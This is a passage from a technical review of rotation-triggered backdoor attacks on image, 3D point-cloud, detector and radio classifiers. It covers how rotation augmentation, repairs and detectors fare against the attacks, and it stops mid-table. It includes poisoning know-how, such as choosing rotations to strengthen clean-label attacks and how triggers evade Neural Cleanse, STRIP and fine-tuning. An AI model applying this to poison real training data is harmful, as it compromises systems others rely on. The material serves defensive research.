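Rotation has a different role in PointBA's clean-label attack, where the trigger is a small ball near the object. If the target class is "table", the poisoned examples are tables with a ball beside them, correctly labelled as tables.

The network learns little about the ball from such examples, because it can already predict the label from the table's shape. Li and colleagues therefore also rotated each poisoned table by up to 25°. They chose the rotation so that a clean network's features for the rotated table were as far as possible from its features for other tables. This makes the shape less useful for predicting the label, so the network relies more on the ball.

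They measured the contribution of rotation by training PointNet++ on three versions of the poisoned data.

| Treatment of the poisoned shapes | Success on ModelNet10 | Success on ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|
| Ball only | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| Ball and a random rotation | 31.6% | 33.2% |
| Ball and a chosen rotation | 53.8% | 48.6% |

The chosen rotation more than doubled the success rate on both datasets. Across all four networks and three datasets, the clean-label attack succeeded between 46.8% and 82.5% of the time, still well below the rates for attacks with changed labels.

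After training, the attacker adds only the ball and does not rotate the object. The success rate therefore measures how well the ball works as a trigger, even though every poisoned training shape was also rotated. Each shape had its own rotation, so the network had no single trigger angle to learn.

The attack could still have created a rotation backdoor by accident. The only rotated shapes in the training data belonged to the target class, "table", so an unusual orientation predicted that label. Testing the network on rotated shapes without a ball would show whether this happened, but Li and colleagues do not report such a test.

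### Rotation as a baseline in later work

Other groups have since repeated the 10° rotation attack from PointBA as a baseline for their own attacks. Gao and colleagues tested it at a poisoning rate of 10% on the same three datasets and four networks. Its success rate ranged from 91.4% to 98.3%, counting only shapes from outside the target class.

Clean accuracy fell more than in the original. The drop averaged 1.8 percentage points and reached 3.8 for PointCNN on ModelNet40. The doubled poisoning rate may be part of the reason.

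The most recent figures come from *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which replaced PointCNN with a newer network, PointNext, and compared five attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%. One attack rotates the shape and another adds a ball. A third, IRBA, designed by Gao and colleagues, bends the shape by blending many small local rotations and enlargements. The other two make small optimised changes to the positions of points, across the whole shape in IBAPC and in selected patches in SPBA, Feng and colleagues' own attack. The table shows averages over four networks without any defence.

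| Attack | ModelNet40: clean accuracy | ModelNet40: success | ShapeNetPart: clean accuracy | ShapeNetPart: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.73% | – | 98.83% | – |
| Added ball | 89.82% | 98.43% | 98.64% | 99.73% |
| SPBA | 89.17% | 97.58% | 98.38% | 98.60% |
| 10° rotation | 89.08% | 95.69% | 98.35% | 98.11% |
| IBAPC | 88.70% | 94.80% | 97.78% | 96.48% |
| IRBA | 89.15% | 94.09% | 98.00% | 97.41% |

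Rotation came third on both datasets, ahead of two more elaborate attacks, though Feng and colleagues describe its attack performance as "limited". On these undefended networks, it trailed SPBA by only 1.9 points on ModelNet40 and 0.5 on ShapeNetPart. Unlike SPBA, a rotation trigger requires the attacker only to alter data, not to control the training.

These repetitions used the same kind of benchmark as the original, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such data do not fully capture the sensor noise and uneven density of real scans. The results confirm that rotation works as a trigger on clean, aligned shapes, but they add little evidence about shapes scanned in arbitrary poses.

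Recent papers rate rotation poorly as a trigger mainly because augmentation can weaken it. *Information Blackhole* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists both PointBA's rotation and NRBdoor among the early triggers that preprocessing or augmentation can weaken. The paper studies backdoors in networks that reconstruct point clouds instead of classifying them. It tests the added ball, IRBA and a third trigger that deforms the shape, but not rotation.

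## Training-time tests: augmentation, fine-tuning and pruning

Whether a rotation backdoor survives ordinary training depends on how the developer trains the network. The developer may train on the poisoned data with or without rotation augmentation, or may fine-tune a network that already has the backdoor on clean data.

Nearly all the success rates given so far come from training without rotation augmentation. That is realistic for image networks. Wu and colleagues surveyed standard classifiers and object detectors in 2022 and found none that used rotation augmentation, and the techniques that included it stayed within 30° in either direction. Rotation augmentation is more common in 3D work. Yang and colleagues list random turns about the vertical axis among the standard augmentations for point clouds.

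Augmentations that don't change a shape's angle do little to weaken a rotation trigger. Li and colleagues tried random scaling and jitter, which moves each point slightly, and the attack success rate fell by no more than 5%. Feng and colleagues also tried shifting the shapes and deleting up to a fifth of their points. A 10° trigger that worked 96.7% of the time without augmentation still worked at least 95% of the time with any one of these augmentations.

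### What augmentation does to the angles

Rotation augmentation is different because it changes the feature the backdoor depends on. Suppose every object in the training data starts upright. The developer's software rotates each training image by a random angle chosen uniformly between $-a$ and $a$. This includes the poisoned images, because the software cannot identify them.

The clean images then cover the angles from $-a$ to $a$, and the poisoned ones cover $\beta-a$ to $\beta+a$, where $\beta$ is the trigger angle. Both ranges are $2a$ wide. Wherever they overlap, clean images therefore outnumber poisoned ones by $(1-\rho)/\rho$ to one, which is 99 to one at a poisoning rate of 1%. For an ideal classifier that knows the total angle $x$, the probability of the target label is

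$$P(y_t \mid x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{where only clean images fall} \\ \rho & \text{where both fall} \\ 1 & \text{where only poisoned images fall} \end{cases}$$

The classifier therefore gives the target label only in the part of the poisoned range that clean images do not reach:

$$\max(a,\ \beta-a) < x < \beta+a$$

Every training image rotated by an angle between $a$ and $a+\beta$ is poisoned. This range includes the trigger angle $\beta$ only if $\beta > a$. If the augmentation reaches or exceeds the trigger angle ($a \ge \beta$), the trigger stops working at $\beta$, but the backdoor still works at angles within this range.

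Wu and colleagues tested their road-sign networks at 5° intervals, with and without augmentation of up to 45° in either direction. The table compares the vulnerable ranges they found with those this argument predicts.

| Trigger angle | Measured, no augmentation | Predicted, ±45° | Measured, ±45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 25° to 45° | 45° to 75° | 65° to 80° |
| 90° | 75° to 110° | 45° to 135° | 60° to 135° |

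The upper ends match well, but the measured ranges start 15° to 20° later than predicted. Natural tilt explains most of the difference. Some signs already lean before the software turns them, so clean images spill a little past $a$. If natural tilt follows a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, as in the angle model, the target label becomes the likelier one only above

$$x^* = a + z\sigma, \qquad \text{where } \Phi(-z) = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

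At a poisoning rate of 1%, $z$ is about 2.3. With the 5° spread from the earlier worked example, the vulnerable range should start at about 57°, and the next angle Wu and colleagues tested was 60°. The 30° backdoor's vulnerable range started one tested angle after that. Only a third of its augmented training images fall in the strip beyond 45°, so the network had fewer examples to learn from. Even at its most vulnerable angle, the attack succeeded only about 60% of the time.

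A developer who tested the augmented network only at 30° would have found almost no sign of the backdoor. But the new range is less convenient for the attacker, because the object has to lean by 65° or more, which looks much stranger than a 30° tilt. Accidental activation is also less likely, because few signs slip that far on their own.

For the 90° trigger, which lay well outside the augmented range, augmentation helped the attacker. The width of the vulnerable range grew from 35° to 75° because the software also rotated the poisoned images, which taught the network to respond to many angles around 90°.

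### Road signs and faces

Success at the original trigger angle follows the rule closely. The table gives the rates for ten poisoned stop signs and for 400 poisoned signs of many kinds.

| Poisoned images | Augmentation | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 stop signs | None | 57% | 73% | 79% | 86% |
| 10 stop signs | ±15° | 0% | 66% | 86% | 90% |
| 10 stop signs | ±30° | 0% | 0% | 73% | 97% |
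| 10 stop signs | ±45° | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| 400 signs of many kinds | None | 58% | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| 400 signs of many kinds | ±15° | 1.1% | 60% | 82% | 82% |
| 400 signs of many kinds | ±30° | 0.7% | 1.0% | 52% | 82% |
| 400 signs of many kinds | ±45° | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 74% |

Every trigger within the augmented range failed, and every trigger beyond it worked more than half the time. Augmentation of ±45° cut the 15° trigger's success rate from 58% to under 1% but left the 90° trigger's at 74%. For the stop signs, some triggers beyond the range became stronger. The 90° trigger's success rate rose from 86% to 97% with ±30° augmentation, probably because random rotation turned ten poisoned pictures into many different ones.

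The angle model also gives the predicted success rate, as long as the trigger angle is no more than $2a$:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta-a}{\sigma} - z\right)$$

The attack's success rate depends on how far the trigger angle lies beyond the augmented range. With a gap of 15° and a spread of 5°, the formula predicts 75%. The measured rates at that gap are 60% and 52% for signs of many kinds, and 66% and 73% for stop signs. With no gap, the formula predicts 1.0% at a poisoning rate of 1%, whatever the natural tilt, and the measured rates for signs of many kinds are 1.1%, 1.0% and 0.8%. That agreement is partly luck, because some of these successes are probably ordinary errors. Triggers well inside the range should score practically zero, but they still scored between 0.5% and 0.7%.

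The protection reduced accuracy on road signs only slightly. Every network trained with ±45° augmentation scored at least 96.8% on upright signs, compared with 97.7% for the clean network.

The rule fits faces less well. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with VGGFace. When the attacker targeted one person with five poisoned photographs, triggers within the augmented range worked on at most one of the ten test photographs. But when the attacker poisoned 100 photographs of many people, the 45° trigger still worked 58% of the time and the 30° trigger 23% of the time under ±45° augmentation, although both should have failed by the overlap argument.

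One possible reason is that the network could use more information than the total angle. The augmentation software that Wu and colleagues used leaves black corners by default, and their size reveals how far it turned the photograph. A network that compared this with the tilt of the face could tell that a poisoned face was already tilted before the augmentation. Or the fine-tuning may have been too short for the network to learn every person at every angle. Whatever the reason, augmentation that only just reaches the trigger angle is not a dependable defence, even for classifiers.

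### Turning through the full circle

If the random rotations cover all 360°, clean images appear at every angle, leaving no range of angles unique to the backdoor. Wu and colleagues tried this and found that the attack's success rate fell to about zero for every trigger angle.

Wu and colleagues argue that such training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, especially road signs, whose meaning can depend on orientation. A left-arrow sign turned upside down has an arrow pointing right, so a network trained on both left-arrow and right-arrow signs at every angle would see nearly the same picture with two different labels. They do not give a figure for the loss of accuracy, but studies of 3D shapes give some idea of it.

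Zhang and colleagues, who designed the rotation-invariant network RIConv, trained and tested each network on shapes turned about the vertical axis and, separately, on shapes turned in any direction. With turns in any direction, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 85.0% for PointNet++ and from 91.3% to 84.5% for PointCNN. The second task is harder, so augmentation doesn't account for the whole drop.

*Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (Ning, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives a closer measurement. They trained PointNet on objects from KITTI, a dataset recorded for research on self-driving cars. Its clean accuracy was 85.5% with small random rotations in training, and fell to 80.0% when they added rotations of up to 360° about all three axes. A developer with no particular reason to suspect a backdoor would be giving up a lot of accuracy.

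### Why object detectors resist

Augmentation protected the object detectors much less. In Wu and colleagues' misclassification attack, the detector labels a rotated bottle as a person. The table shows how often the attack succeeded and how often the same detector found an upright bottle.

| Augmentation | 15° trigger: called "person" | 15° trigger: upright bottles found | 45° trigger: called "person" | 45° trigger: upright bottles found |
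|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 69.0% | 99.2% | 86.0% |
| ±15° | 96.2% | 36.3% | 98.9% | 89.4% |
| ±30° | 94.6% | 32.6% | 98.4% | 76.0% |
| ±45° | 94.2% | 28.3% | 95.8% | 65.5% |

Even ±45° augmentation lowered the success of the 15° trigger by only five points, although the same augmentation had eliminated the 15° trigger on road signs. As Wu and colleagues explain, augmentation does not change the angle between the bottle and the scene around it. The attacker rotates the bottle by $\beta$ and leaves the scene upright. The augmentation then turns the whole picture by some angle $\varphi$, so the scene leans by $\varphi$ and the bottle by $\beta+\varphi$. The angle between them is still

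$$(\beta+\varphi)-\varphi = \beta$$

so the detector can go on using it.

This explains the high success rates but not why the detector missed more upright bottles. With the 15° trigger and ±45° augmentation, it found only 28% of them, down from 69% without augmentation. A detector that measured the relative angle accurately would still detect a bottle that stands straight in its scene.

The pasting may be the cause. The test bottles, like the poisoned ones, were cut out of other photographs, and every bottle the attacker pasted into the training set was labelled "person". Augmentation makes the angle harder to judge, so the detector may have come to rely more on the cut-outs' unnatural edges, which the upright test bottles also have. In that case, part of the 94% success rate comes from a backdoor that responds to pasted bottles at any angle. Testing the detector on photographs that already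 contained upright bottles would check this explanation.

Augmentation weakened the hiding attack more clearly. Without augmentation, the backdoored detector missed 84.5% of bottles turned by 15° and 92.0% of those turned by 30°. With ±45° augmentation, it missed 58.7% and 61.6%, respectively. A clean detector missed 36.4% at 15° and 49.1% at 30°, so some of the backdoor's effect remained. However, the clean detector was trained without augmentation. It would likely have missed fewer turned bottles with augmentation, so the backdoor's remaining effect is probably larger than these figures suggest.

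The strongest augmentation also lowered average precision on the ordinary test images by about two points.

### The axis matters in three dimensions

Li and colleagues found that augmenting the training data with randomly rotated 3D shapes stopped their trigger, a rotation about the vertical axis, only when the random rotations were about the same axis. Tipping a chair forwards or backwards hardly changes the direction it faces, so the training set still contains no correctly labelled chair that faces 10° away from the rest.

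By the same reasoning, random rotations about the vertical axis, which Yang and colleagues call standard, should do little against a trigger that tilts the object off the vertical. Li and colleagues had found that such tilts work as triggers at least as well as vertical-axis rotations on undefended networks.

Feng and colleagues later tested the defence on PointNet++, trained on ModelNet40 with 10% of shapes poisoned by a 10° turn about the vertical axis. Random turns of up to 10° about the same axis cut the attack's success rate from 96.7% to 7.7%. The trigger angle is at the edge of the augmented range, where the formula above gives $\rho/(1-\rho)$, or 11%.

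Clean accuracy also fell, from 89.6% to 86.8%. Under the same augmentation, it did not fall by more than one percentage point for any of the four other attacks in the comparison. The larger drop probably occurred because the augmentation gave many of the rotated shapes the same orientation as clean shapes but left their wrong labels unchanged, which made them ordinary labelling errors.

Random turns of up to 10° about all three axes protected less well, leaving the attack's success rate at 30.5%. Feng and colleagues do not explain the difference. The extra tilts may make it harder for the network to judge which way a shape faces. They also spread the clean shapes over many more orientations, so fewer of them closely resemble a triggered shape. More random rotation therefore does not necessarily defend better against a particular trigger.

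Ning and colleagues' results on KITTI extend the evidence to objects from real street scenes. At a poisoning rate of 5% and without any preprocessing, their version of PointBA's rotation trigger worked on between 63% and 92% of test objects, depending on the network. With PointNet, the most resistant of the six, they then added preprocessing steps one at a time:

| Preprocessing during training | Clean accuracy | Success |
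|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 62.8% |
| Removal of outlying points | 84.5% | 61.7% |
| The same, plus random rotation up to 20° | 85.5% | 1.0% |
| The same, plus random rotation up to 360° about all axes | 80.0% | 1.3% |

Removing outlying points had almost no effect on the attack, as expected, since a rotation adds no points. Applying rotations of up to 20° stopped the attack with no visible loss of accuracy.

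Ning and colleagues say that the 20° turns were about the $x$-axis, whereas PointBA's trigger turns shapes about the $z$-axis. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding about axes, but the two papers most likely label their axes differently. If they do not, rotation about the wrong axis can sometimes work.

### Random phase shifts in radio signals

For radio signals, the counterpart of rotation augmentation is a random phase shift. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried this defence in 2019 and rejected it. With a signal ten times as strong as the noise, clean accuracy fell from 80% to 52% when they shifted the training signals at random, and to 37% when the receiver also shifted each test signal.

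They conclude that random phase shifts are not an effective defence against the attack. But their evidence is about the defence's drawbacks, and they do not report how often the trigger still worked. It probably worked much less often if the shifts were large. A QAM16 signal looks the same after a quarter turn, so random shifts of up to 45° in either direction cover every orientation it can have. By the overlap argument, no phase is then left for a trigger.

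The size of the accuracy loss is puzzling because shifting a signal's phase never changes its modulation type, whereas turning an arrow can change what a road sign means. A network should in principle be able to learn all the phases without confusing the types. The 37% figure is also worse than guessing between two equally common types, so it may come from a classifier that distinguishes more than two of the dataset's 11 types. A larger network or longer training might have reduced the loss, but Davaslioglu and Sagduyu do not report trying either.

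### Fine-tuning, pruning and repair

Developers often start from a network that someone else has trained. If it contains a backdoor, they can no longer add augmentation to its original training, but they can try to repair the network with a small set of clean data. Xu and colleagues tested four such repairs on their GTSRB networks with the 16° trigger.

The simplest test is fine-tuning, which means training the network further on clean examples. After 30 epochs, or passes through the data, the attack's success rate had barely changed.

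Pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, on the assumption that the backdoor uses neurons that ordinary images don't activate. Xu and colleagues had to remove more than 95% of the neurons before the attack's success fell substantially, and by then clean accuracy had also dropped sharply. One reason may be that few neurons serve only the backdoor. Gidaris and colleagues found that features learned for detecting orientation also work well for recognising objects, so a neuron that helps detect the tilt may also be active on upright signs.

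The other two methods are more elaborate. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean data, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity, especially which parts of the image produce the strongest response. Mode connectivity repair (MCR) uses clean data to find a path of well-performing networks between two trained ones and picks a network from that path. The table shows the attack success rates after each repair, with an ordinary patch trigger for comparison.

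| Repair | Patch | 16° rotation | Six-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.79% | 99.97% | 99.92% |
| NAD | 0.21% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| MCR | 0.14% | 61.97% | 64.48% |

Both methods removed the patch backdoor almost completely. NAD did not weaken the rotation backdoor, and MCR left it working on 62% of triggered signs. Clean accuracy after the repairs was 97.7% and 98.4%, slightly higher than before, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have had no reason to suspect the repair had failed.

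NAD's failure follows from the failure of fine-tuning. NAD trains the original network to imitate a fine-tuned copy, so it depends on fine-tuning having at least partly removed the backdoor from that copy.

It is unclear why fine-tuning failed. The lack of signs tilted by 16° in clean images means that nothing in them contradicts the attacker's rule, but this alone does not explain the failure, because clean images contain no patches either and the patch backdoor was easy to remove. Perhaps the patch response depends on a few specialised neurons that change during retraining, while the rotation response relies on features the network also uses for clean images, so retraining preserves them. Xu and colleagues did not test this.

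The results also come from one dataset and one architecture. BATT's images probably kept the black corners that rotation creates, so the network may have been responding partly to those. A backdoor that relied only on the tilt of the sign might be easier or harder to remove.

The developer could also try to repair the network by fine-tuning it on clean, correctly labeled images rotated past 16°. These images would contradict the attacker's rule, and the augmentation results suggest that the repair would work. If the developer used the same software as the attacker to rotate them, they would also have the same black corners as the attacker's images. Xu and colleagues do not report such a test. By the overlap argument, the rotations would have to reach well past the trigger angle, which the developer normally does not know.

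### Other triggers for the same backdoor

Repair tests usually measure whether the original trigger still works. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong test, because a network can stop responding to the original trigger but keep the backdoor.

Their argument concerns the features that a network computes just before it chooses a label. A trigger works by moving an input's features into a region that the last layer maps to the target label. To estimate the direction of this move, Abad and colleagues take the average features of triggered inputs, $\mu_{\text{trig}}$, and of clean ones, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$, and compute

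$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

In their experiments, moving the features along $d$ greatly raised the target label's score and hardly changed the others. Any input change that moves the features the same way should therefore activate the backdoor, even if it looks nothing like the original trigger. Abad and colleagues prove that such alternative triggers exist, under assumptions about how robust the trigger and the model are.

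An optimiser then searched for alternative triggers by making small changes to the pixels, favouring changes that produced the target label and moved the features along $d$. The experiments covered three image datasets, two convolutional networks and three repair methods: fine-tuning, NAD and the newer BAN, which works on the network's internal features. Even where a repair had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

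Small, carefully chosen pixel changes can also make a network without a backdoor give a chosen label, so a success rate this high does not by itself prove that the backdoor is still there. Abad and colleagues therefore measured how closely the changes followed the backdoor direction. They found that a standard attack that ignored this direction could reach the same region of feature space with comparable success. That fits their account, but it also makes the backdoor hard to distinguish from the network's general weakness to such attacks.

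None of the four backdoors they studied used rotation. The closest was WaNet, which warps the image slightly and so, like rotation, moves pixels instead of adding a pattern. Their definition of a trigger requires the triggered input to stay close to the original, and they acknowledge that this closeness is hard to specify for spatial transformations.

Wu and colleagues' augmented road-sign networks nonetheless show something similar with rotation alone. A 30° backdoor that no longer responded at 30° still responded at 65°. The most natural alternative trigger for a rotation backdoor is another angle, which a developer can search for by testing the repaired network across the full 360°.

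### Networks that ignore rotation by design

Rotation augmentation teaches a network to ignore the angles it has seen in training. Some networks are built to ignore rotation, so a defender who uses one does not need to guess the trigger angle.

RIConv is one of these. The table compares its accuracy on ModelNet40 with that of two ordinary networks for three combinations of training and test rotations.

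| Network | Vertical axis in both | Any direction in both | Vertical axis, then any direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 89.3% | 85.0% | 28.6% |
| PointCNN | 91.3% | 84.5% | 41.2% |
| RIConv | 86.5% | 86.4% | 86.4% |

The last column also shows a limit of augmentation. PointNet++ and PointCNN were trained on shapes turned about the vertical axis but still failed on most shapes turned in other directions. RIConv's accuracy hardly varied. It is three to five points less accurate than the other two networks when objects stand upright, but slightly more accurate than both when objects can face any way.

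By Manoj and Blum's theorem, a rotation backdoor should be impossible in a rotation-invariant network such as RIConv. RIConv appeared two years before the first rotation backdoor on 3D shapes, and Zhang and colleagues tested only its accuracy. The closest to a direct test comes from Fan and colleagues, who tried and failed to plant a backdoor triggered by rotation alone in MeshCNN, which is also rotation-invariant. Wang and colleagues' class-wise rotation experiments also suggest that RIConv would resist such a backdoor, but LGR-Net did poorly in those experiments, which is a reason to test a network instead of trusting its description.

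Invariance to rotation doesn't protect against other kinds of trigger, as Fan and colleagues showed when their distorted rotation succeeded on MeshCNN. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker could get around rotation augmentation by combining rotation with another kind of trigger, such as a patch, and the same would apply to rotation-invariant networks.

Exact rotation invariance is harder to build for images, because rotating an image by most angles requires blending neighbouring pixels. It would also be the wrong goal for a road-sign classifier, which has to distinguish left arrows from right arrows.

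## Tests of stealth and detection

Researchers call a backdoor attack stealthy for at least four reasons: the model keeps its accuracy on clean inputs, the triggered inputs look natural to people, each triggered input differs little from its original by some numerical measure, or automatic detectors miss the attack. An attack can be stealthy in one sense but not in another. *SoK* describes WaNet, which warps images slightly, as stealthy in the image but not in the features that a network computes from it. Only nine of the 183 defence papers in that review report how stealthy the tested attacks were.

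All the main rotation studies measured clean accuracy, and most found small drops. A defender learns little from this check, because ordinary test images are rarely rotated far enough to activate the backdoor.

### What a human inspector would see

Xu and colleagues describe their rotated images as more natural to people, and therefore stealthier, than images with earlier triggers. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues report asking viewers. The description is plausible for a sign that leans by 16°, though less so if the picture also has black corners. A quarter turn is hard to miss. In RotBench, people correctly named the orientation of a photograph at least 97% of the time. But someone who notices a tilt may not suspect an attack, since real signs sometimes lean.

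In the training data, the wrong label is more suspicious than the tilt. An inspector who finds a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign can see the mistake without knowing anything about rotation triggers. The difficulty is finding one. If the inspector checks $k$ randomly chosen images, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned image is

$$1-(1-\rho)^k$$

A random sample of 100 images has a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned image at BATT's poisoning rate of 5%, and a 63% chance at a rate of 1%. The chance is only 1% at a rate of 0.01%, the rate at which Wu and colleagues poisoned four stop signs. Checking the images with the largest estimated tilt first should help considerably, at least against large trigger angles.

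### Distance from the original

The usual pixel-by-pixel distance between an image and its altered copy is

$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^2}$$

This measure suits triggers that add a pattern to an image, but not triggers that move the image. For example, if a picture has alternating black and white vertical stripes, each four pixels wide, shifting it sideways by four pixels swaps the color of almost every pixel. The distance is nearly the largest possible, yet a viewer sees the same stripes. Rotation has a similar effect wherever an image contains edges.

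For 3D shapes, Li and colleagues give a bound on how far rotation moves each point. The bound is 8.7% of the point's distance from the axis at 5°, and it rises to 17.4% at 10°, the angle they use in their main experiments.

This bound is based on how far individual points move, so it can overstate the visible change. Turning a round table about its centre moves the points on its rim, but the table still fills the same space. A measure that first aligned the two shapes as well as possible would give a distance of zero for any rotation. Whether a rotation counts as a small change therefore depends on whether the measure treats orientation as part of the shape.

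Fan and colleagues' noise level for NRBdoor, their distorted rotation, has a different problem. As printed, the formula sums signed entries, so positive and negative ones cancel. For a pure rotation about one axis, the two sine terms disappear and leave

$$2(\cos\theta - 1)$$

The noise levels that Fan and colleagues report are a poor guide to how visible a trigger is. Under the formula as printed, a 10° rotation scores −0.03 and a 45° rotation scores −0.59. Stretching a shape by half along one axis and shrinking it by half along another scores zero, though the distortion is obvious. If the formula should have used absolute values, a 10° rotation would score 0.38, about the same as the mildest triggers in their paper.

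All these distance measures also require the original image, which a defender rarely has. When a camera photographs a tilted sign, for example, there is no upright copy to compare it with. The measures can therefore describe an attack, but a detector has to use other information.

### Searching for a patch

Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, examines a trained model. For each label $t$, it searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that would make the model give that label to every image:

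$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_i \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask selects which pixels to replace, the pattern sets their new values, and the last term penalises large masks. With a patch backdoor, the target label needs an unusually small mask, because the patch alone is enough to trigger the backdoor. An anomaly index measures how far a label's mask size lies from the median, relative to the typical spread. A value above 2 counts as a detection.

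Wu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on four backdoored networks, and it detected none of them. With 45° and 90° triggers, the anomaly index was 1.01 and 1.03 for road signs and 0.09 and 0.72 for faces, all too low to flag a backdoor. This is unsurprising because Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that puts the same values in the same places in every image, whereas the pixels that a rotation changes depend on the image.

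Xu and colleagues visually compared the patterns that Neural Cleanse recovered. For an ordinary patch backdoor, it found something close to the trigger, a white square in the lower right corner, but they call the patterns it found for BATT meaningless. They don't report an anomaly index or detection rate.

Neural Cleanse can represent dark triangles in fixed places, so its failure to find them is evidence against the explanation that BATT's networks respond to black corners. The evidence is weak because the search may have settled on another small pattern that also produced the target label.

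SentiNet, another detector, looks for a small region of the input that dominates the model's decision. Xu and colleagues again judged the result only from pictures. In their heat maps, SentiNet located the patch in images with a patch trigger but found no trigger region in BATT's rotated images.

Trigger inversion is the general method of reconstructing a trigger from a model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, found it effective in some settings, which covered more than half of the programme's datasets. According to the report, the method assumes that the trigger is consistent and small in feature space, and it can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same label.

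More flexible inversion methods may handle rotation better. In *REFINE*, a newer inversion-based defence called BTI-DBF cut BATT's success rate from almost 100% to 13% on VGG-16 and 4% on DenseNet-121, but the rate stayed at 99% on the vision transformer.

### Searching for an angle

A defender who suspects a rotation trigger does not need to search through pixels. The unknown is a single number, so it is possible to rotate clean images through the full circle and count the labels. For each label $t$ and angle $\theta$, the quantity to watch is

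$$S_t(\theta)=\Pr\big[f(R_\theta x)=t \;\big|\; y\neq t\big]$$

In a backdoored model, the share of images from other classes that receive the label $t$ after a rotation of $\theta$ should have a high peak for one label over a limited range of angles.

Wu and colleagues tested their road-sign networks at rotations 5° apart, and the results show such peaks. The network with the 30° trigger was vulnerable at several of the 72 angles, any of which would have revealed the backdoor. They ran the sweep to study the attack, with the target label already known, and did not test it as a detector.

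A real detector would need to compare the suspect network with a clean one, because some signs look like others when rotated. It would also need a separate count for each original class, since averaging across classes would hide a backdoor that affects only stop signs. Even then, the sweep could miss a trigger that combines rotation with something else, such as a patch.

### Blending images together

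STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends each incoming image with several clean ones and looks at the label probabilities $p_k$ that the model gives to the blends. If a patch is present, it usually survives the blending and the model keeps giving the target label. The predictions then have low entropy, where the entropy of one prediction is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Wu and colleagues set STRIP's threshold so that it rejected 10% of clean images. It caught 9.7% of road signs rotated by 45° and 10.5% of those rotated by 90°. For faces, it caught 2.0% and none, respectively. Rejecting 10% of all images at random would have worked about as well on signs and better on faces.

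When STRIP blends a rotated image with an upright one, it may destroy the rotation cue. Triggered faces had higher entropy than clean ones, but STRIP flags unusually low entropy. Flagging unusually high entropy might catch these faces, but triggered and clean road signs showed no clear difference in entropy.

### Filtering the training data

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are used to find poisoned examples in the training set. Both require a network trained on the suspect data, and both work only if that network's features separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

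Spectral signatures takes the features $h_i$ of the images with a given label, finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most, and scores each image by

$$s_i=\big(v\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2$$

where $\bar h$ is the average. It then removes the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones. Activation clustering divides the features into groups and removes a group that looks suspicious. The table shows the average results that Wu and colleagues report, with poisoning rates of 0.3% for signs and 0.1% for faces.

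| Data and trigger | Spectral signatures: poisoned images removed | Spectral signatures: clean images removed | Activation clustering: poisoned images removed | Activation clustering: clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, 45° | 77% | 18% | 80% | 40% |
| Signs, 90° | 75% | 18% | 59% | 38% |
| Faces, 45° | 4% | 15% | 76% | 14% |
| Faces, 90° | 40% | 15% | 40% | 14% |

The loss of clean data is large because the defender does not know the target label and has to filter every class. The face dataset had about ten poisoned photographs, so the rule removes about 15 of the roughly 100 photographs in each class, which matches the 15% loss. With the 45° face trigger, spectral signatures removed a smaller share of poisoned photographs than of clean ones.

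Results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed, which the averages don't show. With the 90° face trigger, spectral signatures detected no poisoned photographs in three of five runs. The backdoor's average success rate after filtering was about 57%, which would be consistent with it working about 96% of the time in those three runs and hardly at all in the other two.

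Activation clustering was similarly erratic on road signs. It removed more than 98% of the poisoned images in four runs and none in the fifth, and the attack's success rate averaged about 15%. Wu and colleagues attribute these runs to the 90° trigger, but the averages in their table fit the 45° trigger.

A defender can use this variation by training several networks with different seeds. Two of the five face runs exposed the poisoned photographs. If each run independently has a 40% chance of exposing them, three runs have a 78% chance of doing so at least once, though five runs give only a rough estimate of the chance per run. Inspecting the flagged images by hand, rather than discarding them all, would avoid losing more clean data with each run.

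The radio experiments offer some further support for clustering. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu searched a network's activations for poisoned signals, using a statistical outlier test and clustering. When few samples were poisoned, the outlier test failed but clustering still worked. Their network separated only two signal types, which may have made the poisoned group easier to find than it would be among 43 kinds of sign.

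### Newer detectors and BATT

The 2022 tests used detectors from 2018 to 2020. *IBD-PSC*, a 2024 paper on detecting triggered inputs, tested BATT's 16° rotation against STRIP and three newer methods.

TeCo, from 2023, corrupts an image in several ways and checks whether the prediction is about equally robust to each. SCALE-UP, also from 2023, multiplies all the pixel values and flags an image whose label stays the same. IBD-PSC, the paper's own method, amplifies the model's parameters instead of the image.

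The table gives two measures of detection. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of triggered images caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: F1 | ImageNet, 200 classes: AUROC | ImageNet, 200 classes: F1 |
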